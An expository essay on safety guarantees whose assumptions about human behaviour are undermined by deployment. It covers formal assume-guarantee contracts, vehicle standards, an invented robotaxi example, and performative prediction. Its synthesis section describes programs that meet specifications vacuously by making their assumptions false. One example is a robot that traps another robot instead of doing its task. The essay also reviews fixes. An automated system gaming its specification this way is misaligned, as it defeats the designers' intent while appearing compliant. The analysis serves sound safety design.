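# When a deployed system changes the human behaviour its safety guarantee assumes

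## What a guarantee assumes about people, and how deployment can change it

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will prevent some harm or keep it below a stated rate. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have long had to support such claims, and makers of automated vehicles now face similar demands. Nearly all these claims are conditional. For example, a braking system may be guaranteed to stop a car within forty metres if the road is dry and the tyres have tread. Some conditions concern people, such as that the driver is watching, that pedestrians mostly wait at the kerb, or that a hospital keeps enough nurses on the ward to answer an alarm.

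People, unlike road conditions, change their behaviour in response to the system. If they change it enough, a condition that held during testing becomes false, and the guarantee no longer applies even though no part of the machine has failed.

Several fields have encountered this problem, mostly under different names. Traffic-safety researchers call any change in people's behaviour after a system is introduced behavioural adaptation. They call it risk compensation when people take more risk because they are better protected. Machine-learning theorists use the term performative prediction when using a model changes the data or outcomes it predicts. The most exact vocabulary comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically.

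### Contracts and their environments

In formal methods, a conditional promise is written as an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the environment and G is a guarantee about what the system will do. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) compares a contract to a component's datasheet. An environment is valid if it satisfies A, and an implementation is valid if it satisfies "if A, then G". The environment covers everything outside the system that the guarantee depends on. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) gives road curvature, lighting, weather, network latency and human behaviour as examples.

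The idea has had several names, as *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) recounts. Bertrand Meyer promoted it for software libraries as "design by contract", and engineers later applied it to machines with physical parts. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) extends it to probabilistic requirements, which allows guarantees such as "at most one collision per million encounters".

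A guarantee that depends on an assumption can hold even when the promised outcome doesn't happen. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises the team's owners a win provided that no player is injured. If a striker tears a ligament and the team loses, the coach has still kept the promise, because in logic "if A, then G" is true whenever A is false. Likewise, when any contract's assumption fails, the maker hasn't broken the contract, but the harm it was meant to prevent can still happen.

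Narter and colleagues write contracts for an automatic emergency-braking system. The part that issues driving commands relies on three assumptions. The first is that the nearest obstacle starts 20 to 30 metres away. The second is that the hazard signals match the measured distance, with "urgent" at 10 metres or less and "warning" between 10 and 15. The third is that the road always becomes clear again eventually, which is needed because the contract also guarantees that the car will never stop for good. An earlier version assumed only that each signal would keep switching off, so the two signals could alternate for ever and the car would never move. The contract treats the distance to the obstacle as an input from the surroundings. This is reasonable for a parked lorry, but less so for a pedestrian who has learned that the car always stops, because the distance then depends partly on the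 car.

What connects a proof to a street? The mathematics concerns a model of the system, and only an assumption carries the result over to the real thing. Li and colleagues call the assumption a "bridge" and write the step as

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here m is the model, x is the data used in the design, w is the real system, e is its real environment, u stands for all four together, and ⊨ means "satisfies". This means that if the model satisfies the guarantee on paper and the assumption holds, the deployed system satisfies the guarantee in the world. If the assumption fails, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. One of their examples is "no distribution shift", which assumes that the situations a system meets in use follow the same statistical pattern as the data its designers used to calibrate it.

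Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this kind of proof for AI systems in general. A verifier would certify that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. They require the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. They recognize that this is a heavy demand, noting in a footnote that the use of powerful AI will probably create novel situations, so one should assume the data will shift.

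### Assumptions about people in existing standards

Engineers already write down assumptions about human behaviour. In 2022 the standards body IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for automated vehicles that lists a minimum set of these assumptions. An overview by IEEE (2022) gives the example of a driver near a pedestrian on the pavement. The driver could allow for the chance that the pedestrian will leap into the road at any moment, or only for what experience makes likely. Under the standard, the vehicle should plan for behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each type of road user and driving situation, the standard lists the quantities that need a bound, such as a pedestrian's speed.

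How often people do something depends on the place and period. Studies collected by IEEE's working group on the behavioural safety of automated driving report an average pedestrian speed of 1.5 metres per second on one kind of crossing, and up to 12.4 metres per second for a jaywalker running at an intersection. If automated vehicles become common and people begin to dart out more often, an act that was too rare to count as foreseeable can become foreseeable, even though the wording of the standard has not changed. The same overview cites a German rule that lets designers assume a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Tyres and brakes physically limit how hard a vehicle can brake, but only habit limits how many pedestrians step out. The working group says its standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios.

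Regulators can also limit where a system operates. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its own speed for long stretches. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It may operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic, which removes most of the assumptions about how people on foot behave. Assumptions about the driver are still needed. The regulation requires that any on-board display the driver is using for other activities switch off as soon as the car asks the driver to take over, and that the car perform a manoeuvre to minimise risk if the driver does not respond. Its drafters evidently expected drivers to turn to other activities when they had less driving to do.

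Research papers rarely state assumptions about human behaviour. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring, and labelled them by subject. Assumptions about the model made up 53.8% of all labels. Subtracting the published shares from the total leaves about 1.9%, or roughly a dozen of the 637 labels, for human behaviour and equipment faults combined. This count understates what engineers know, because the survey left out research on how people interact with machines. The coding scheme also defines the environment and other agents as "exogenous", meaning that their behaviour does not depend on the system.

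### When deployment makes the assumption false

Assumptions can fail for reasons outside the deployed system. Snow falls on a city whose planners assumed dry roads, or a national parliament changes the rules on crossing the street for reasons unrelated to automated cars. These causes would have made the assumption fail even without the system. An assumption is endogenous when its truth depends on what the deployed system does. The same event can be an outside cause in one case and an effect of deployment in another. For example, a law that lets pedestrians cross anywhere is an outside cause if it would have passed without the automated cars, but an effect of deployment if the council passed it because the cars always stop.

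*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) describes the mechanism in robotics, using a vehicle that has to predict where the others around it will go. Engineers first let the vehicle drive with no safety margin and record its prediction errors over many interactions. They use those errors to calculate a margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of cases, then add it to the vehicle's planning. But the others move differently around the more cautious vehicle, so the recorded errors no longer represent the traffic it faces, and the calculated probability of safety no longer applies. The paper calls this an "endogenous distribution shift". The other agents in its simulations were planning algorithms, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate its size among humans.

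Three groups of people may respond to a system. Users operate it or ride in it, like the driver who looks away from the road. Bystanders, such as pedestrians, never chose the system but share a street or a market with it. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention drivers who might grow more aggressive around autonomous vehicles. Institutions might remove a traffic light because the cars yield without it, or cut a hospital's night shift because the alarm is reliable. An institution's response can be the hardest to undo, since the staff or equipment that served as a backup may be gone when needed.

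A response function describes how people behave for each way the system might behave. If it is flat, people carry on as before whatever the system does, and the assumption is safe from this kind of failure. People may also respond helpfully, for example by taking more care around an unfamiliar machine. The assumption can fail when people respond by taking more risks.

### An invented example: the robotaxi

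The numbers in this example are invented. An encounter is a car approaching a pedestrian near the kerb. Human drivers yield in one in eight encounters. Pedestrians step out unexpectedly 10 times per 1,000 encounters, and one in 1,000 of these step-outs ends in a collision. That makes 10 collisions per million encounters.

A company designs a robotaxi on the assumption that people will step out in front of it at most 10 times per 1,000 encounters, a rate that a street count would confirm. The robotaxi brakes much faster than a human driver and hits someone in only one step-out in 10,000. It also yields more often than a human driver, in 60% of encounters. The company multiplies the assumed step-out rate by the collision risk per step-out and promises at most 1 collision per million encounters.

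Pedestrians, though, follow the response function

r = 5 + 40y,

where r is the number of step-outs per 1,000 encounters and y the share of encounters in which the car yields. With human drivers y is 0.125 and r is 10, just as the company measured. With the robotaxi y is 0.6 and r is 29.

| | Human drivers | Robotaxi, as promised | Robotaxi, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters in which the car yields | 12.5% | 60% | 60% |
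| Step-outs per 1,000 encounters | 10 | 10 (assumed) | 29 |
| Collisions per step-out | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Collisions per million encounters | 10 | 1 | 2.9 |

The robotaxi has cut collisions by 71%. The company expected it to prevent 9 collisions per million encounters, but it prevented 7.1 because pedestrians changed their behaviour. The share of a measure's expected safety benefit that behavioural adaptation cancels is called the offset, and here it is 1.9 out of 9, or about 21%. A city that had to choose between these cars and human drivers should still choose the cars, but the guarantee is false because the collision rate is nearly three times the guaranteed rate.

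The two verdicts have different thresholds. The robotaxi would lose its advantage over human drivers only if step-outs rose above 100 per 1,000, ten times the old level. Under this response function that cannot happen, since even a car that always yielded would face 45. The assumption fails above 10, which is the rate human drivers face, so it holds only if the robotaxi yields no more often than they do. Between 10 and 100, the car keeps its advantage over human drivers but its guarantee has no support. We therefore can't infer much about a guarantee from the fact that an offset is partial. An offset of 5% leaves a policy with most of its benefit, but it is enough to break a proof that has no slack.

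A promise can lose its support and still be true. If the robotaxi hit someone in only one step-out in 30,000, collisions would come to just under 1 per million even with 29 step-outs per 1,000. The promise would then be true by luck, because the argument for it would no longer apply. In either version of the example, the company has not strictly broken its contract, because it promised a result only for streets with at most 10 step-outs per 1,000.

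Because fewer people end up in hospital, the gap between the guaranteed and actual injury rates matters little when deciding whether to allow the cars. It matters when somebody else relies on the guaranteed rate. Engineers chain contracts together, so that the guarantee of one part becomes the assumption of the next. In the braking system of Narter and colleagues, for example, one component guarantees that it will keep issuing motion commands, and the vehicle assumes that they will keep coming. A city that closes an emergency ward because of the "1 per million" figure is also using a guarantee as an assumption, and it will have planned for about a third of the injuries that arrive.

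Measuring again and correcting the figure isn't enough either, because redesigning the car to fit the new figure can change how often people step out. Suppose the company now assumes 29 step-outs per 1,000 and redesigns the car to hit someone in only one step-out in 29,000, which would restore the promise. If part of the redesign is to make the car more cautious, so that it yields in 80% of encounters, step-outs rise to 37 per 1,000 and the new assumption is also false. A better measurement is enough for snow because the car's design doesn't affect how much it snows.

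The example assumes a slope of 40, but for a real system someone has to estimate it. Proofs can establish which kinds of response leave a guarantee valid whatever the numbers are, but they can't be used to find the numbers. Controlled experiments can show that protection or courtesy changes how people behave, but they are usually short and rely on volunteers who know they are in no real danger. Crash records measure the outcome that matters most, the 2.9 in the example, under real conditions and over years, though the count may change for reasons other than pedestrians' habits. In medicine and online search, where organisations record predictions and outcomes in bulk, researchers can sometimes measure how much using a model has changed the outcomes. Usage logs show what people do with a system month by month, but not what they would have done without it. Testing people's skills with the system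 switched off provides some of that comparison. For institutions, the evidence is mostly a small number of case histories, often chosen because something went wrong.

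## Proofs about systems that can make their own assumptions false

Computer scientists have studied endogenous assumptions most precisely in reactive synthesis, a setting without people in which a tool automatically builds a program from a specification of what it should do. No engineer writes the program, so none can use common sense to correct for flaws in the specification's wording. When the specification has the form "if A, then G", synthesis tools regularly produce programs that satisfy it by making A false.

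### How a system can succeed by breaking its assumption

A reactive program, such as a lift controller, continually exchanges signals with its environment. Synthesis treats this exchange as an endless game in which the environment and the system take turns. The environment chooses the inputs, such as button presses, and the system chooses the outputs, such as opening a door. Together their moves form an infinite run. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move after every possible history. If the system has a strategy that produces only runs that satisfy the specification, whatever the environment does, that strategy is the program. If no such strategy exists, the specification is "unrealizable" and synthesis cannot produce a program.

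Many useful specifications are unrealizable until the designer adds an assumption. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2018) gives the example of a sender that must keep transmitting a packet until the receiver acknowledges it, then move on to the next packet. No program can do this if the network loses everything from some moment on. The designer therefore assumes that the receiver will eventually acknowledge a packet that the sender keeps sending, and asks the synthesis tool for a strategy that satisfies "if A, then G", where A is this assumption and G is the original specification.

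An implication is false in only one case, when A is true and G is false. Bloem and colleagues write this as a table of payoffs to the system, in which the numbers only rank the outcomes:

| | A is false | A is true |
|---|---|---|
| G is false | 1 | 0 |
| G is true | 1 | 1 |

A run in which the system delivers G scores no better than a run in which A fails and the system delivers nothing. Logicians call an implication vacuously true when it holds only because A is false. The coach in the earlier example could keep the promise vacuously by injuring one of the team's own players in the last few minutes.

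Their worked example has two signals, a request r from the environment and a grant g from the system. The specification is

(□◇r ∧ □(r → ○(¬r W g))) → □(r → ○g).

Here □ means "at every step", ◇ means "at this step or a later one", and ○ means "at the next step". The expression ¬r W g means that r stays off until g comes on, or forever if g never does. The assumption is therefore that requests never stop permanently and that the environment never repeats a request before it has received a grant. The guarantee is that the system grants each request at the next step.

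Suppose the system never grants a request. The guarantee becomes false when the step after the first request passes without a grant. The environment can then either send another request, which breaks the rule against repeating itself, or stay silent, which breaks the rule that requests keep coming. Either way A is false and the implication is true, so a system that does nothing counts as correct. At a pedestrian crossing, the request is a press of the button and the grant is the green signal. A controller that never showed green would meet its specification, because the people waiting would have to press again or give up.

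A program can also use this freedom when somebody else breaks the assumption. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system whose specification assumes that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When more arrive, the system meets its specification whatever it does, so it may stop serving all of them, including those it could have handled. By the same logic, a small change in people's behaviour could mean that a synthesized system no longer has to meet any of its guarantees.

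For components that have to work together, Bloem and colleagues propose a different ranking: 1 when both A and G hold, 0.75 when only G holds, 0.25 when only A holds, and 0 when both fail. The system that never grants anything then comes last. They compared eleven existing approaches and found none that was correct, did as well as possible when assumptions failed, kept trying when success was uncertain, and also helped the environment satisfy the assumptions.

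### A stricter reading, and the case it misses

Synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic takes a lot of computation, so many tools accept only a restricted form called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". GR(1) specifications combine safety and liveness properties. A safety property forbids something, such as two grants at once, and any breach happens at a definite moment. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, or to keep happening, so no finite wait proves a breach.

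GR(1) tools use a stricter form of the implication than the payoff table does. The system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the system that never grants, because that system misses its deadline one step after the first request, before the environment has violated any assumption.

The loophole returns if the guarantee requires a grant eventually instead of at the next step. The system still grants nothing, but it has never definitely failed, because a grant could still come. The environment still has to repeat itself or fall silent. Bloem and colleagues point out that the stricter reading accepts this system.

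### The robot that trapped its neighbour

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows what an existing GR(1) tool, slugs, does with this freedom. The example is a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way between the rows is through the middle column. A robot starts in the lower right corner and has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever. A moving obstacle starts in the lower left corner. In each round, the obstacle moves at most one cell, then the robot sees where it went and also moves at most one cell. Neither can enter an occupied cell.

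If the obstacle stayed in the middle column forever, the robot could never cross. The specification therefore assumes that the obstacle is another robot that keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners, which requires it to leave the middle column from time to time.

The designers wanted the robot to take turns with the obstacle. It should wait in its corner until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then move into the middle and wait there until the obstacle reaches the upper right corner. It can then move up and continue to the upper left. The robot returns by the same manoeuvre in reverse, and both machines keep completing their rounds forever.

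In the strategy slugs produced, the robot also waits while the obstacle passes through the middle to the upper row. It then drives to the lower left corner and stays there permanently. If the obstacle does not set off at once, the robot parks in the middle column and never leaves. Either way, the obstacle can no longer complete its rounds, which makes the assumption false. The specification therefore counts as satisfied, although the robot has never visited the upper left corner.

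To exclude such strategies, Majumdar and colleagues keep the implication and add a second requirement. Write L(f) for the set of infinite runs that can occur when the system follows strategy f, L(A) for the runs that satisfy the assumption, and pfx for the set of finite beginnings of some runs. The strategy f is non-conflicting if

pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A)).

A strategy f passes this test if, whatever has happened so far, the environment can still satisfy A while the system keeps following f. Once the robot has parked in the lower left corner, the obstacle can never return there, so the slugs strategy fails the test, but the turn-taking strategy passes.

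This requirement can't be added to the specification as an extra clause, because a specification of this kind is checked against one run at a time. Consider a run in which the environment cycles forever through three states without reaching the state that A requires. The strategy behind the run may be non-conflicting if an exit towards that state was open on every cycle, but it is conflicting if the system had closed the exit. The run is identical in both cases. An investigator therefore can't tell from a log of what happened whether a system left its environment free to behave as assumed, and also needs to know which other moves were open at each point.

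The extra requirement about all possible continuations adds little work to synthesis in theory. The usual GR(1) algorithm has three nested loops, each of which recalculates a set of states until nothing changes. It gives the same rank to states from which the system can force its goal to be reached and states from which it can only keep A from coming true. The new algorithm separates them with a fourth, innermost loop, which admits a state only if some path to the system's goal remains. With d nested loops of this kind, the work grows as n to the power d/2, rounded up to a whole number, where n is the number of states. The exponent is 2 for both three and four loops, so the work grows as n² in either case. This result applies to algorithms that handle whole sets of states at once. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their method is theoretically slower for algorithms that go through states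 one by one.

In tests on mazes of several sizes, the two algorithms gave noticeably different results. The usual algorithm returned a strategy that blocked the obstacle in every maze.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
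| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

In the mazes with three columns, the new algorithm's programs are larger mostly because they do the real task. Majumdar and colleagues repeated the test with an obstacle that could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so that no strategy could trap it. The usual algorithm then had to solve the real task, and its program for the 3 × 20 maze grew from 64 states to 3,926, compared with 6,000 for the new algorithm. In the 63 × 2 maze, the real task explains only about a third of the extra size, since the usual algorithm needed 4,938 states for it and the new one needed 15,465. In every maze, though, the program that trapped the obstacle was smaller than the programs that did the real task.

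### Choosing assumptions that no system can falsify

Non-conflictingness restricts the system's strategy, but a designer can instead restrict the assumption so that no strategy could make it false. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, an early statement of this principle, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) argued that an assumption should constrain only the environment, so the environment must be able to satisfy it whatever the system outputs.

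Chatterjee and colleagues also wanted assumptions to be as weak as possible, and an example from their work on hardware shows why. A system must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant anything in the step after a "cancel" signal or after another grant. This is impossible if the environment cancels at every step. Assuming that the environment never cancels removes the problem, but the resulting system would ignore the cancel signal. It is enough to assume that after each request there is a later step in which the environment doesn't cancel. It makes sense to keep assumptions about people weak too, since each unnecessary requirement is one more that they can break. However, the same work showed that a single weakest assumption does not always exist.

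Bloem and colleagues describe a test that D'Ippolito, Braberman, Piterman and Uchitel proposed in 2013 for checking that an assumption A constrains only the environment. The designer swaps the players' roles, giving the environment A as its goal and treating the system as its opponent. If the environment has a winning strategy, A is compatible with the specification, and every system that a tool could build from that specification is "assumption-preserving", meaning it never prevents the environment from fulfilling A.

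The test needs no new synthesis algorithm, but Bloem and colleagues call the condition rather strong. The original maze fails it because the strategy that slugs found lets the robot make the assumption about the obstacle false. A designer who required the test would have to reject that specification, even though the turn-taking strategy satisfies it without falsifying the assumption. The version with the jumping obstacle passes.

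Brenguier reached nearly the same conclusion by a different approach. An assumption is ensurable if, after any history that leaves it possible, the environment has a strategy that makes it true. Brenguier proved that, for the standard class of specifications, the ensurable assumptions are exactly those that no strategy of the system can rule out while they are still possible. Any assumption that mentions only inputs and permits at least one sequence of them is ensurable, because the environment can play that sequence regardless of what the system does. Brenguier recommends these input assumptions for environments whose behaviour doesn't depend on the system's outputs.

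An assumption can be possible to satisfy and still be unreasonable. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, therefore require three properties:

- Sufficient: under the assumption, the system can win from every position from which the two players could win by cooperating.
- Implementable: the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does.
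- Permissive: the assumption excludes no run in which the system achieves its goal.

Permissiveness matters because the environment may have goals too. In one of their examples, the environment's goal is to settle permanently in a certain position. One candidate assumption would require it to keep leaving that position, so it could comply only by giving up its goal. A permissive alternative forbids only the move that would make the system's goal impossible, so both players can achieve their goals.

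Anand and colleagues build their assumptions from three kinds of simple rules about moves. The environment must never make a certain move, must make it only finitely often, or must keep making at least one of a group of moves if the opportunity keeps recurring. Their algorithm takes time at most proportional to n⁴ for a game with n positions. Finding the smallest set of liveness conditions, as Chatterjee and colleagues had tried to do, is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

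### Surroundings that are free to comply and don't

All these conditions concern what the environment is able to do. Majumdar and colleagues also explicitly require that the environment satisfy A whenever the system allows it, and their strategy then ensures both A and G. When the environment is another machine, an engineer can meet this requirement by writing A into that machine's specification, which is the use Anand and colleagues have in mind. An engineer cannot do the same for pedestrians, and Bloem and colleagues advise scepticism about any assumption that concerns a human operator.

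Suppose a car yields to everyone, and its safety guarantee assumes that pedestrians wait at the kerb until it has passed. The car's strategy is non-conflicting, because in every encounter, after any history, the pedestrian can still wait. The swapped-roles test also succeeds, because a pedestrian can wait whatever the car does. The assumption is only about what pedestrians do, so by Brenguier's result it is ensurable. The robotaxi company's figure of 10 step-outs per 1,000 encounters passes for the same reason, although it was wrong by a factor of nearly three. Of the conditions above, the waiting assumption fails only permissiveness, because it excludes harmless runs in which somebody steps out and the car stops in time. A weaker assumption, that nobody steps out too close for the car to stop, removes most of that objection, but people who have learned that the car always yields can break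 it too.

The non-conflicting condition requires only that some continuation satisfies A, however unlikely that continuation is. Majumdar and colleagues recognise a version of this limit. Their condition presupposes a "maximally flexible" environment that can use any opening the system leaves. Suppose the obstacle has reached the upper row but must return to the lower left corner to recharge before it goes on. By then the turn-taking robot is standing in the middle and blocks the way back. The route to the upper right is open, but this obstacle can't take it without recharging. Similarly, a person may have an option that is open but too slow, tiring or dull for them to realistically take.

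Liveness assumptions are also too weak for most of what a safety case needs from people. They require only that something happens infinitely often, so a pedestrian who waits at the kerb once a year forever would satisfy them. A fixed bound, such as a maximum walking speed, fits better because a GR(1) specification can include it as a safety assumption.

More recent work has moved away from treating the environment as an opponent. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) uses the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room if every door keeps opening. A hostile environment would open each door while the robot was far away and shut it as the robot approached. Real doors are more likely to follow their own pattern, with some opening regularly and others staying shut. The robot should then clean whatever rooms it can reach. It should also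 be "graceful", meaning that it never makes an assumption impossible to fulfil, for instance by blocking a door for ever.

Krishna and colleagues' method first computes a graceful strategy for every subset of assumptions that might hold. While the robot runs, monitors estimate which doors keep opening, and the robot picks among the stored strategies with probabilities based on those estimates. They prove that the robot's choices almost surely settle on the best strategy for the doors that keep opening. On their test problems, this took at most a few hundred steps. When some assumptions fail, such a system keeps as many of its guarantees as it can, whereas the flight control system could abandon them all.

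However, the proof assumes that the system's strategy, as long as it is graceful, does not affect which assumptions the environment fulfils. Doors plausibly meet this condition, but applying it to people means assuming that they do not adapt their behaviour in the ways that matter here.

Krishna and colleagues use a small game to show what happens without it. Eve represents the system and Adam the environment, and each has a penny. In every round, Eve shows heads or tails, and Adam, who has seen her choice, shows a side of his own or sits out. The assumption is that Adam shows each side infinitely often. The guarantee is that the two players match on each side infinitely often. Eve can't stop Adam from showing either side, so he can satisfy the assumption whatever strategy she uses.

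Suppose Adam always shows the opposite of Eve's coin. If Eve holds up heads until he matches her, he shows tails forever. The assumption is then false, so Eve meets her specification without a single match. If she alternates between heads and tails regardless, he alternates too. The assumption is then true, but they still never match, so she fails. Eve has taken no option away from Adam, yet her choice of strategy decides whether the assumption holds. No test of the environment's freedom will detect that this assumption is endogenous, and Krishna and colleagues have to exclude this Adam by definition.

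### What is left to evidence about behaviour

Some methods try to predict what the environment will choose. In rational synthesis, which Bloem and colleagues review, every component has a goal, and the tool proposes strategies that no component would gain by abandoning. Other methods treat the environment as random, with known probabilities for its moves. Either approach could represent a pedestrian who steps out more often in front of a car that yields. But the designer would first have to supply the pedestrian's goals or the probabilities, which are facts about behaviour that no synthesis tool can derive. In another proposal from the same review, the controller calls on a human operator, with some notice, when it can no longer enforce its guarantee. That adds the assumption that an operator who seldom has to act will be ready when called.

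The proofs are still useful where people are involved, because they can identify designs that make compliance impossible. If a car gave its driver a tenth of a second to take over, the assumption "the driver takes over when asked" would fail the swapped-roles test, and engineers could reject the design without surveying drivers.

The non-conflicting condition can also expose some irreversible changes, if the designer has included them in the model. It covers every history that can occur under the system's strategy, including those in which the environment has made an irreversible move. Suppose a hospital may abolish its night shift once an alarm has proved reliable. After that, no continuation contains a nurse who answers at night, so an alarm that allows the hospital to reach this point fails the condition. The same alarm would pass if the designer left this option out of the model.

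Habits are different because people can reverse them at any moment. A pedestrian who has stopped waiting could start again tomorrow, so every history has a continuation in which the assumption holds. A car that encourages stepping out and a car that doesn't therefore both pass. To tell them apart, a designer needs the response function and has to estimate its slope by observing people.

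## Mathematical models of predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast rests on an assumption about people who can read it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work on the problem, describes a formal reply from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts in a separate paper that year. All three argued that a forecast can change people's behaviour and still come true.

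### When a published forecast can come true

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast ŷ, between 0 and 1, of a candidate's share of the vote. Some voters read it and change their minds or stay at home, and the candidate ends up with the share R(ŷ). R is a response function like the pedestrians', with the forecast in place of the car's behaviour. The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point of R.

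A graph of R, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the result on the vertical axis, shows why a fixed point exists. The forecast and the result are equal along the diagonal. For a forecast of 0, the result can't be lower than 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. For a forecast of 1, the result can't be higher than 1, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

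For example, suppose that R(ŷ) = 0.7 − 0.3ŷ, because supporters relax when their candidate seems to be ahead. A pollster who privately expects 55% and publishes that figure will be wrong, since the candidate will get 53.5%. If the pollster publishes about 53.8% instead, the candidate gets about 53.8%.

The argument holds only if R is continuous, meaning that its curve has no breaks. Suppose the candidate's supporters all vote if the forecast is below 50%, giving the candidate 55%, but many stay at home if it is 50% or more, giving the candidate 45%. Then no published forecast can be correct. R has such breaks for every real electorate, because votes come in whole numbers. But if voters react at many different forecasts, each break is tiny and some forecast will be almost exactly right. The problem arises when many people react at the same threshold, or when one powerful institution reacts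 at a threshold of its own.

Economists disagreed about how useful the result was. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating predictions have "conceptually at least one correct" version. Even when a correct prediction exists, the pollster can't calculate it without knowing R, and there may be more than one. If people withdraw their savings when they expect others to, "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" can both be accurate forecasts for the same bank, and publishing either one helps to bring it about.

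Governments face a related problem when they use a statistical pattern to choose a policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made an argument now called the Lucas critique, that the patterns in economic models summarise decisions people made under earlier policies. People will decide differently under a new policy, so the pattern may disappear once a government relies on it. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Some economists inferred that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But workers and firms who expect higher inflation build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears. The critique applies equally to a safety case that assumes a habit measured before deployment will last.

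### The distribution map

Morgenstern considered a single forecast for a whole economy. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and that prediction can affect them. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) founded the study of such effects in machine learning. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologise", performs an action instead of describing it.

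A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, and z is one person's data, usually some features and an outcome. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about that person. The aim of ordinary training is to find the θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map D, which gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data once the model is in use. The pedestrians' rule r = 5 + 40y was a simple distribution map whose only parameter was y, the share of encounters in which the car yields.

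The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z follows D(θ).

Because θ affects both the predictions and the data, there are two ways to define the best model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces:

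θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, where z follows D(θ_PS).

A performatively stable model is a fixed point of retraining, so an institution can check for stability by collecting data after deployment, fitting a new model to them and seeing whether the new model does any better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimality is much harder to check, because the institution would have to know how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

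### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. To give it a concrete meaning, imagine two equally large groups of borrowers, X = +1 and X = −1, and let Y = 1 mean that a borrower defaults. The probability of default is

½ + μX + εθX,

and the model predicts ½ + θX. Here μ is how far each group's default rate lies from one half when no model is in use, and ε is how strongly predictions affect outcomes. The loss is the squared difference between the outcome, 0 or 1, and the prediction.

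When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second default before the bank uses any model. The model that best fits these data has θ = 0.2 and predicts exactly those rates. When the bank deploys it, the first group's default rate rises to 74%. The bank retrains and gets θ = 0.24, which raises the rate to 74.8%, so the next model has θ = 0.248. Each new θ is μ plus ε times the last one. The sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the predicted and actual rates are both 75%.

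The performative risk in this example is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ². It is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333, which retraining never reaches.

| θ | Predicted default rate, first group | Actual rate once in use | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (fitted before deployment) | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
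| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

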